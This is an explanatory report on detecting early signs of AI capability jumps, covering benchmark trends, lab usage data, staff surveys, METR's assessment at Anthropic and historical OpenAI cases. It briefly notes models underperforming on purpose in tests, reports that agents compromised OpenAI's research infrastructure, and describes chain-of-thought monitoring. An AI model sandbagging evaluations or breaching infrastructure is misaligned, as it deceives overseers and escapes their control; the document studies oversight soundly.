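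Developers usually monitor simpler signals during training. The Forum's account of leading indicators focuses on quick benchmarks and on loss measured on scientific or technical text, which can show progress before a model is good enough for ordinary tests. An unexpectedly low score can also be a warning, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. The Forum also says some developers are trying partial credit and tasks of graded difficulty.

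These indicators are better at detecting a jump partway through training than at forecasting one before training starts. The Forum admits that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world ability from a gain on a particular benchmark. Many developers decide in advance how large a gain will prompt more thorough tests.

### How long does it take to recognise a break in the trend?

People outside the labs look for jumps in public indices. Epoch AI took scores for 149 models up to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a record on its index, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The fit was best when the lines met at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The date is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in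 October 2024.

An April break is odd, because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The break probably appears early because the method forces the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's newer analysis, with data from September 2026, shows a step when reasoning models came out, with their line starting about 4.7 points above the line for other models. The two lines would cross around February 2024 if extended backwards, so a method that allows a bend but no step will place the bend months too early.

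Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method could raise an alarm. In simulations where all models began to improve twice as fast, it took two to three months under moderate noise, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. They then applied the method to real data and estimated that progress had become 1.95 times faster in 2024. This was the clearest acceleration in the data, but it would not have set off the alarm because it fell below their threshold of 2.

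A single extreme score can hint at a jump sooner than a change in the trend can. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models implies a 90% probability that a new record in mid-December 2024 would fall between 129 and 139. OpenAI's o1 came out that week and scored 142.7. OpenAI's two September reasoning models had still been within the expected range. An outside observer could therefore have had good reason to suspect a jump about three months after the September releases, or slightly later, since Epoch AI drew this line with hindsight. Establishing that the pace itself had changed took much longer, and the study that dated the change to April 2024 used 20 months of later data.

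People had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to Anthropic's report on the model, the measured speed-up rises from 1.86 times to 4.28 times when the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that a faster trend might have started. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Epoch AI had not yet given the model an official score and that outside estimates put it on the existing trend line.

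Later data support Todd's reading for the industry as a whole. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the trend for that date was 162.0. In early April, that score would have been three points above the trend, well within the expected range. It would still have been a large step for Anthropic, whose previous best was 155. The step looks smaller in the index because the index tracks the best model from any company, and OpenAI had already reached 158.6 in March.

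Epoch AI also notes that its evidence of acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. Laboratory biology might follow a quite different trend.

### What weakens an early test

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score, which can happen quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a small rise in capability moves a score near 50% about 13 times as much as a score near 98% or 2%, so a test that is much too hard is as uninformative as one that is much too easy. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score on the index less certain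 at a time when people wanted to know how unusual it was.

Weak elicitation can cause even larger errors. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, with better instructions, tools and software around it. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62%. That 29-point gap is larger than the typical error of any of their six forecasting methods. A lab could therefore choose a good forecasting method and still miss a dangerous ability, particularly in a half-trained checkpoint, because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

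The last problem is that testing takes time. The Frontier Model Forum says quick comparisons take days, and closer tests of a potentially dangerous model take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive it. Full simulations, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, take even more resources. Testing a checkpoint would let people start earlier, but the Forum considers methods for applying those results to the finished model unreliable.

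When early indicators suggest little risk, developers may give some users access while more thorough tests continue. If an early test misses a jump in capability, those users may therefore have the model before developers finish the tests that might have caught it.

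## What do staff judgement and internal usage reveal?

Employees may start using a new model at work while formal tests are still running. They try it on messier problems than most benchmarks contain and soon form an opinion on whether it can do things the last one couldn't. A company can ask for their opinions or measure how much they use the model. OpenAI has published detailed figures on usage, while Anthropic has relied on staff opinion in its safety decisions.

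### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code and can work through long tasks with limited supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. A fairly small group of heavy users therefore probably accounts for much of the total.

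OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran. Before June 2026, their total running time was below the total working time of the research staff. By mid-August, it had reached 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, roughly what OpenAI would get if every researcher kept one agent running day and night. The count includes agents that other agents start. An agent that takes two hours over a job also adds twice as much to the total as one that finishes the same job in an hour.

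The agents' success rate is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That share is based on six months of pooled work, so it mostly reflects models older than the ones staff were using in August.

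Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These modest signs are quite persuasive, because people rarely stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it elsewhere. High-level planning, however, still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

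OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median AI use among the company's active research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which means it doubled about every five weeks. Over the same period, use rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Lawyers don't train models, so their increase must have come from changes that affected the whole company, such as better tools and a general move from chatbots to agents. Those changes presumably explain a good part of the researchers' increase too.

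### Why did spending jump in late July?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's spending in which the daily median was near zero through February, reached about $50 in April and $150 in June, then stayed almost flat into July. In late July it began climbing steeply, to about $600. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

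This is a reasonable guess, because a new model that reaches everyone at once could produce a flat stretch of spending followed by a steep climb. If people were only getting used to agents, spending would probably rise gradually. If the guess is right, the bend came no more than about six weeks before the public had the model. Outsiders saw the chart only after the release, so only people inside OpenAI could have used it as a warning.

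Price could produce the same curve, however. The chart shows

$$\text{daily spending} = \text{tokens used} \times \text{price per token}$$

If a new model cost three times as much per token as the old one, researchers would only have to use a third more tokens for spending to rise from $150 to $600. The higher price would not necessarily discourage OpenAI's staff, since they aren't billed as customers are.

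Wider access may also raise the median, even if the model is no better. A company may increase the limit on how many agents each person can run, or open a tool to more teams. Ordinary users then get what heavy users already had.

More computing power may also have become available for staff to run agents. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, and some of the idle chips could have gone to running agents for staff just as the curve turned upwards. This is speculation, since OpenAI doesn't report such a transfer, but the timing fits this explanation about as well as it fits Willison's. OpenAI also required staff to run Astra in more secure environments from August 7, and the median continued to rise after that.

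The curve is good evidence that something changed in late July, but only weak evidence that the change was a better model. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing token use for each model at constant prices.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers a longer period. The amount of code a typical Anthropic engineer added to the codebase each day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Still, both increases coincided with known changes in what the models could do, so activity does seem to respond to capability. Anthropic made this connection in hindsight,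 which is easier than working out the cause of a new increase as it happens.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

A lab can run more agents and write more code without improving its models any faster. METR's autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic tried to measure how fast the models were improving. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. That gave Anthropic some reason to make its progress look fast, but METR chose its own methods and took no payment.

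Scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's overall estimate of about double the old pace also draws on redacted evidence, and METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

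Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Scores from later internal models make that hard to believe. According to Brinsa, METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

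Internal scores let an index give earlier warning, but the warning still comes late. A July 2026 note from METR describes faster growth in capabilities as a lagging measure, because researchers can observe it only once a model has the new abilities.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That guess deserves less weight than the 1.9 figure, because Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used. In the public report, one staff researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

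### Can staff be twelve times faster if progress only doubles?

METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the poll is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the two sources of growth in effective compute, which are more training compute and better methods. Call their growth rates $g_c$ and $g_s$. If total growth doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, methods have to improve faster than before by a factor of

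$$\frac{2(g_c+g_s)-g_c}{g_s} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

Methods now have to improve three times as fast if the two sources used to contribute equally to growth, or 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed two thirds of it. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is from methods to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster work alone doesn't bring an equal rise in discoveries. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally:

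$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

If compute for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

That is close to the staff's answer of 12, but the match depends heavily on assuming equal weights. If labour's weight in the formula is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first estimate falls from 4–9 to about 2.7–4.8. If the weight is 0.3, the estimate rises to 10–39. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. The calculation shows that the staff's answer isn't absurd, but it isn't precise enough for a lab to distinguish a true figure of 4 from one of 20.

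### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic has also used more formal surveys to decide whether a model is close to the AI research threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. In November 2025, it surveyed 18 employees who were heavy users of its coding agent about Claude Opus 4.5. According to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, none of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer. The median respondent reported that their productivity had doubled, and the average reported increase was a little over threefold.

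Anthropic repeated the exercise with 16 employees for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it.

A unanimous answer from 16 people doesn't rule out substantial disagreement in the rest of the company. If Anthropic had picked them at random and 17% of all staff would have answered yes, there would still be a 5% chance of getting 16 noes. Anthropic has good reasons to choose people who know the model well, but then the result depends on whom it chooses. Those people also work for Anthropic, and its launch of the model may depend on their answers.

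In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found more specific faults with the survey. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion of very low risk based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key area of research.

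The most serious problem with the survey is that AI could speed up research a great deal before it can replace any one researcher. METR raised the same objection to Anthropic's overall argument. An employee who gets far more done with Opus 4.6 could still truthfully answer that it couldn't take over a junior colleague's job.

Asking about speed is more relevant but also more confusing. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog notes that AI changes which work people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. The researcher is ten times faster at making charts, but without AI might have made only the two that mattered. Cotra's calculation requires an estimate of how much extra time AI's help is equivalent to across all of a researcher's work, including thinking and reading, but someone voting with an emoji may well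 be reporting their speedup on tasks like the charts.

### Checking self-reports against a stopwatch

METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025 shows how wrong people can be about whether AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

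That result applies to older tools, and METR's later trial suggests that AI's effect on developers' speed has since changed. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

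METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

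People are giving up paid work rather than do it without AI. That reluctance is a signal, and perhaps a better one than their guesses at how much AI speeds them up. But the first group also believed that AI was helping when it was slowing them down, so enthusiasm alone doesn't show that AI helps.

Staff reports still deserve some weight. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from just before Mythos Preview was announced, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's result was well above that range. Employees' multipliers may be inflated, but outsiders who discounted them heavily seem to have gone too far.

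A lab could learn more from its staff's judgement by asking the same people the same questions about each new model. If they are always too optimistic by about the same factor, the change from one model to the next would still be informative. The lab could also give a new model to half its researchers a few weeks before the rest and compare how many experiments each half completes. That would separate the effect of the model from changes in price or computing supply, without anyone having to give up AI. The delay would slow the company down somewhat, which is probably the main obstacle.

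### What the figures are tied to

OpenAI has not tied any safety measure to a particular level of spending or agent runtime. It linked its September measurements to its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and announced that it had reached that goal. It also reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay on why businesses will find more work worth doing with AI. Preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability, rather than usage data, prompted the August restrictions on it. OpenAI does argue that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI.

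Anthropic makes a similar proposal in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these from inside the company. The public would learn more, but a high reading would not by itself oblige Anthropic to test more or slow down.

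Anthropic's AI research threshold comes closer to a formal trigger, because it concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Surveys and capability scores can therefore count as evidence that the company has met it. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as a sign that it already has. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private August risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. That is just short of doubling, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because the uncertainty in any of these measurements is far larger than the gap.

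## What did labs do with early signs before 2025?

Until late 2023, no leading developer had a published policy on dangerous capabilities, so a company that noticed something unusual in a new model mostly decided case by case how to respond. OpenAI has left the fullest record of such decisions. It explained some at the time, and others came out years later, when Elon Musk, one of its founders, took the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to court. Former directors and staff testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. But their evidence is mostly about failures, because Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes.

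### The turn to large computers

The clearest case of a lab committing resources in response to an early sign is OpenAI's decision around 2017 to pursue much more computing power. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that several OpenAI projects kept improving as they grew, including programs that learned by playing against themselves, robotics, and recurrent neural networks (an older design for language models). One such network, which OpenAI described in April 2017, was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, but one of its internal units learned to track whether a review was favourable.

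OpenAI responded by seeking far more compute than it had planned for and concentrating its research on a few directions that could use it. That took more money than a nonprofit could easily raise. In 2017 the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. They considered giving Musk a majority stake and four of twelve board seats, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research.

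Altman also approached the government. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, found that in summer 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. He promised one official evidence but never sent it. The talks with Musk failed too. In the end, OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

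The main safety response from these years was the OpenAI Charter of April 2018. In it, the company promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This was an early formal trigger, but it was vague because OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

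OpenAI's search for money soon weakened the promise. In June 2019, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, found that a clause had been added to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed while Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this, and The New Yorker's reporting of such exchanges relied largely on Amodei's notes.

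Outsiders could read about the individual results within months, but the conclusion OpenAI had drawn from them took between one and two years to appear. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would need substantial resources, but it did not mention billions of dollars for computing until it announced the new company in March 2019. Pachocki gave his explanation nine years after the event and benefited from the decision, but the fundraising is consistent with his account.

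### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's researchers then saw the same pattern in language models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 set records on tests it had not been specifically trained for. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with the previous best of 99 (lower is better).

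The trend across model sizes impressed OpenAI's team even more. Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI had already begun the research that became known as scaling laws. He writes that the team looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors they could build just by making it larger. OpenAI acted on this with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

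OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019 but published only a smaller version, 8% of the full model's size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. No rule required OpenAI to withhold them. The company called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

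In May it settled on a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of its earlier stance. The second version had about a quarter of the full model's parameters and the third, in August, had half. OpenAI also let four university groups study the full model before the public had it. OpenAI reported some of what it had learned with the August release:

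- In work by researchers at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times.
- Software for spotting machine-written text was right only about 90% to 95% of the time. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%, because even a 5% error rate means wrongly flagging one genuine article in twenty.
- More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

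OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless misuse of the August version or the partners' findings changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI handled GPT-2 fairly carefully for a model that now looks feeble, and it told the public early. Nobody has said when the team first realised that GPT-2 was unusual, but the first GPT came out in June 2018, so OpenAI probably announced GPT-2 within eight months of noticing. The announcement also included the hypothesis that performance would keep rising with more compute and data, which turned out to be more important than the news about the model itself.

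Clark's verdict five years later is fairly harsh. The misuses that OpenAI listed did happen, but mostly with far better models released much later. The team had also tested too few of its claims. For example, it studied synthetic news but ran no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. Clark suspects that holding the model back encouraged others to build and release their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. Many people at the time thought that holding it back was a marketing stunt.

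OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could not have contained the technology for long. Clark's rough and deliberately cautious estimates put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. The delay did allow some months for research on misuse, but the reaction to it gave OpenAI little reason to announce its next unexpected capability so early.

### GPT-4 and the test in India

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before training finished. It kept the model quiet when training ended in August 2022, but a few outsiders saw it. Microsoft's Bing team received it that summer, considered it much more powerful than GPT-3.5, and started working out how to build it into the search engine. Bill Gates later described a September demonstration in which it answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on an Advanced Placement biology exam.

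On January 23, 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4 came out, Microsoft announced another large investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) describes the terms as close to lending OpenAI to Microsoft until the money is paid back. Microsoft already knew what GPT-4 could do, unlike most other investors, but ChatGPT had also become a sensation, and no public evidence shows which mattered more to Microsoft's decision.

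OpenAI did much more safety work on GPT-4 than on GPT-2. The GPT-4 system card describes about six months of safety research, testing and changes, and more than 50 outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. Those versions couldn't do so effectively, but the testers did not have the final model.

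One of the outside experts, the security researcher Lauren Kahn, told the Financial Times (2023) that the model described how to attack military computer systems in more detail than expected. Kahn and other security testers also found that its answers became considerably safer over the months of testing, so the early access led to changes in the product.

OpenAI did not take all the advice it collected before releasing GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It had asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between developers, and they suggested that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race.

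Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI also defined formal capability thresholds together, and that a model that met one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in another product. A joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021, carried out the reviews, including one of GPT-4.

Several former insiders say that Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI preparations, testified to this at the Musk trial (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). The model ran inside Bing, and users there did not know what they were talking to. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out public traces of a badly behaved Bing chatbot in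 India from late November 2022, more than two months before the launch in Western countries.

Microsoft's explanations have changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". That may well be true of the feature, but it doesn't show which model the feature used two years later. When the New York Times published the allegation in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft later confirmed they had. The same article, which draws on The New Yorker, says that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

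Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of what an employee called "the breach" only when that employee took her aside after a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Fellow director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about India.

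The evidence that a test took place without approval is strong, since it comes from several people and Microsoft seems to have conceded the main point. There is much less evidence about why nobody stopped it. Both companies knew the model was powerful and had agreed on a procedure for it, but one company, or part of it, went ahead without waiting for approval.

GPT-4 finished training in August, and the public learned of it six and a half to seven and a half months later. People who used the new Bing from February 7 were using GPT-4 for five weeks before they learned which model it was. The allegation about India took about 18 months to reach a newspaper.

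### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

ChatGPT differs from the other cases because the important signal came from the public after the release. OpenAI launched it on November 30, 2022 as a "research preview". It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, and developers could already buy access to closely related models. Staff who had been trying GPT-4 for months had little reason to see an older model with a chat interface as a jump.

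Altman announced that ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Capabilities had changed very little when it launched in November 2022, but it made them easier for ordinary people to use, which neither training loss nor benchmarks measure.

OpenAI's board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because the board was used to knowing little. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch. Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's account of events in general, though the two directors agree on this point.

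OpenAI's managers may have innocently thought that ChatGPT did not need the board's attention, if they saw it as a new interface for something already on sale. But that view seems mistaken, because Clark's review of GPT-2 found that misuse of language models had depended less on what the best model could do than on whether a tool was simple enough for anyone to use, and gave ChatGPT as an example. A safety rule that applied only to new models would not have covered ChatGPT.

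Google shifted more resources in response to the usage figures than any other company did. On December 21, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several groups, including some that worked on trust and safety, to build AI products. Pichai later said in an interview that he had not issued a code red himself, though others may have used the phrase in emails. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after the launch of ChatGPT. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind.

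Google learned from ChatGPT that a rival could release a chatbot and be rewarded for it. It learned nothing new about AI, because it had already announced its own chatbot model, LaMDA, in May 2021. It had kept LaMDA from the public partly because a mistake could damage its reputation.

In response, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, according to an internal presentation that the New York Times described in January 2023. The plan included a "green lane" to speed up approval by the staff who check whether products are fair and ethical. The newspaper's reports are the main source for this, and a presentation doesn't show how much the reviews changed. This is the only case here in which a signal led a company to plan for less checking.

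### Reasoning models, from RLSlow to o1

In mid-2023, an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki that training for reasoning models would scale. A pretrained model could learn to form its own chains of thought, the long written reasoning that now comes before an answer. Pachocki and his colleague Szymon Sidor spent that night in the office, thinking about machines smarter than themselves and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this".

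This is an unusually direct description of an informal signal, but it is one person's account, published three years later in an essay that argues for slowing AI development. Pachocki gives no benchmark scores or exact date, and it is unclear how many others at OpenAI saw the result the same way at the time.

OpenAI later developed the method into o1, so it must have moved people and computing power to it, but it has not published how much. In July 2023 it hired Noam Brown, known for building programs that beat people at poker and negotiated with them in the board game Diplomacy, to work on reasoning. The hiring may have been unrelated to RLSlow, since OpenAI was already working on mathematical reasoning.

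The record is better on computing power for safety. In the same month, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers thought OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

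If those estimates are right, the team received between a tenth and a twentieth of what the company had promised. OpenAI had been planning the team since the spring, so the pledge wasn't a response to RLSlow. But it was the main safety investment OpenAI had announced at the time two of its leading researchers became convinced that much stronger models were coming.

### Did a letter about Q* matter?

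The first hint reached the public through a leak. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023 and reinstated him four days later. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources called the letter a key development before the dismissal. According to Fortune (2023), after Reuters asked about it, OpenAI acknowledged in an internal email a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Some staff thought Q* might be a breakthrough toward AGI.

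Later evidence supports part of this story. The news site The Information reported that Pachocki and Sidor had used Sutskever's ideas to build a model called Q* that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI's reasoning project, code-named Strawberry, was formerly known as Q*. Pachocki's essay does not mention Q*, so nobody has confirmed that RLSlow and Q* were the same work. But the people, subject and timing match, so the two are probably related.

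Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. Toner testified in 2026 that the dismissal followed a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than any single action. Murati gave similar testimony.

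That makes it unlikely that the letter had much to do with the dismissal. Mentioning an alarming discovery would have helped the directors defend their decision, but those who have spoken publicly have questioned Altman's candour instead. Some researchers may well have written down their worries. If they did, that was almost the only route open to them, because staff who took such worries outside the company had little legal protection.

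### What OpenAI had in place by the time of o1

On December 18, 2023, about half a year after the RLSlow result, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which tied its releases to tests for dangerous capabilities. Pachocki doesn't say that the result led to the framework, and there are other explanations. OpenAI had made safety commitments to the White House in July, and governments had asked developers for written policies before a summit in Britain in November.

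OpenAI therefore had a process to apply when it released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It rated the model "medium" risk under the framework, a rating that allowed its release. Apollo Research and METR tested versions of the model, and the US and British AI safety institutes had early access to a research version. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 to outside testers, but had no published framework to rate it against at the time. But the tests of o1-preview came towards the end of the 14 months after the RLSlow result. There is no public record of tighter security or any warning to outsiders in the first half of that period.

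One safety measure did come directly from the research. Pachocki writes that the team understood early on that people could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, as long as training never rewarded the model for making that text look good. OpenAI therefore hid the chain of thought from users, so that nobody would have a reason to tidy it up. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, because it also made it harder for rivals to copy the model by training on its reasoning. Pachocki calls that a secondary reason, but OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed competitive advantage alongside monitoring without ranking them, so the ranking rests on his account.

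Reuters published a garbled version of the news almost five months after July 1, 2023. Outsiders could try a reasoning model a little more than 14 months after that date. They got a first-hand account of the early result only in September 2026, after more than three years.

The table gives the lag for each case, from the first sign inside a company to the first public disclosure.

| Case | Early sign | Resources that moved | Safety process | Lag to disclosure |
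|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to large compute, 2017 | Several projects kept improving with scale | Search for billions of dollars, new company, Microsoft deal | Charter with a promise to stop competing | 1 to 2 years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Record scores and a steady trend across sizes | GPT-3, over 100 times larger | Staged release, study by outside partners | At most about 8 months |
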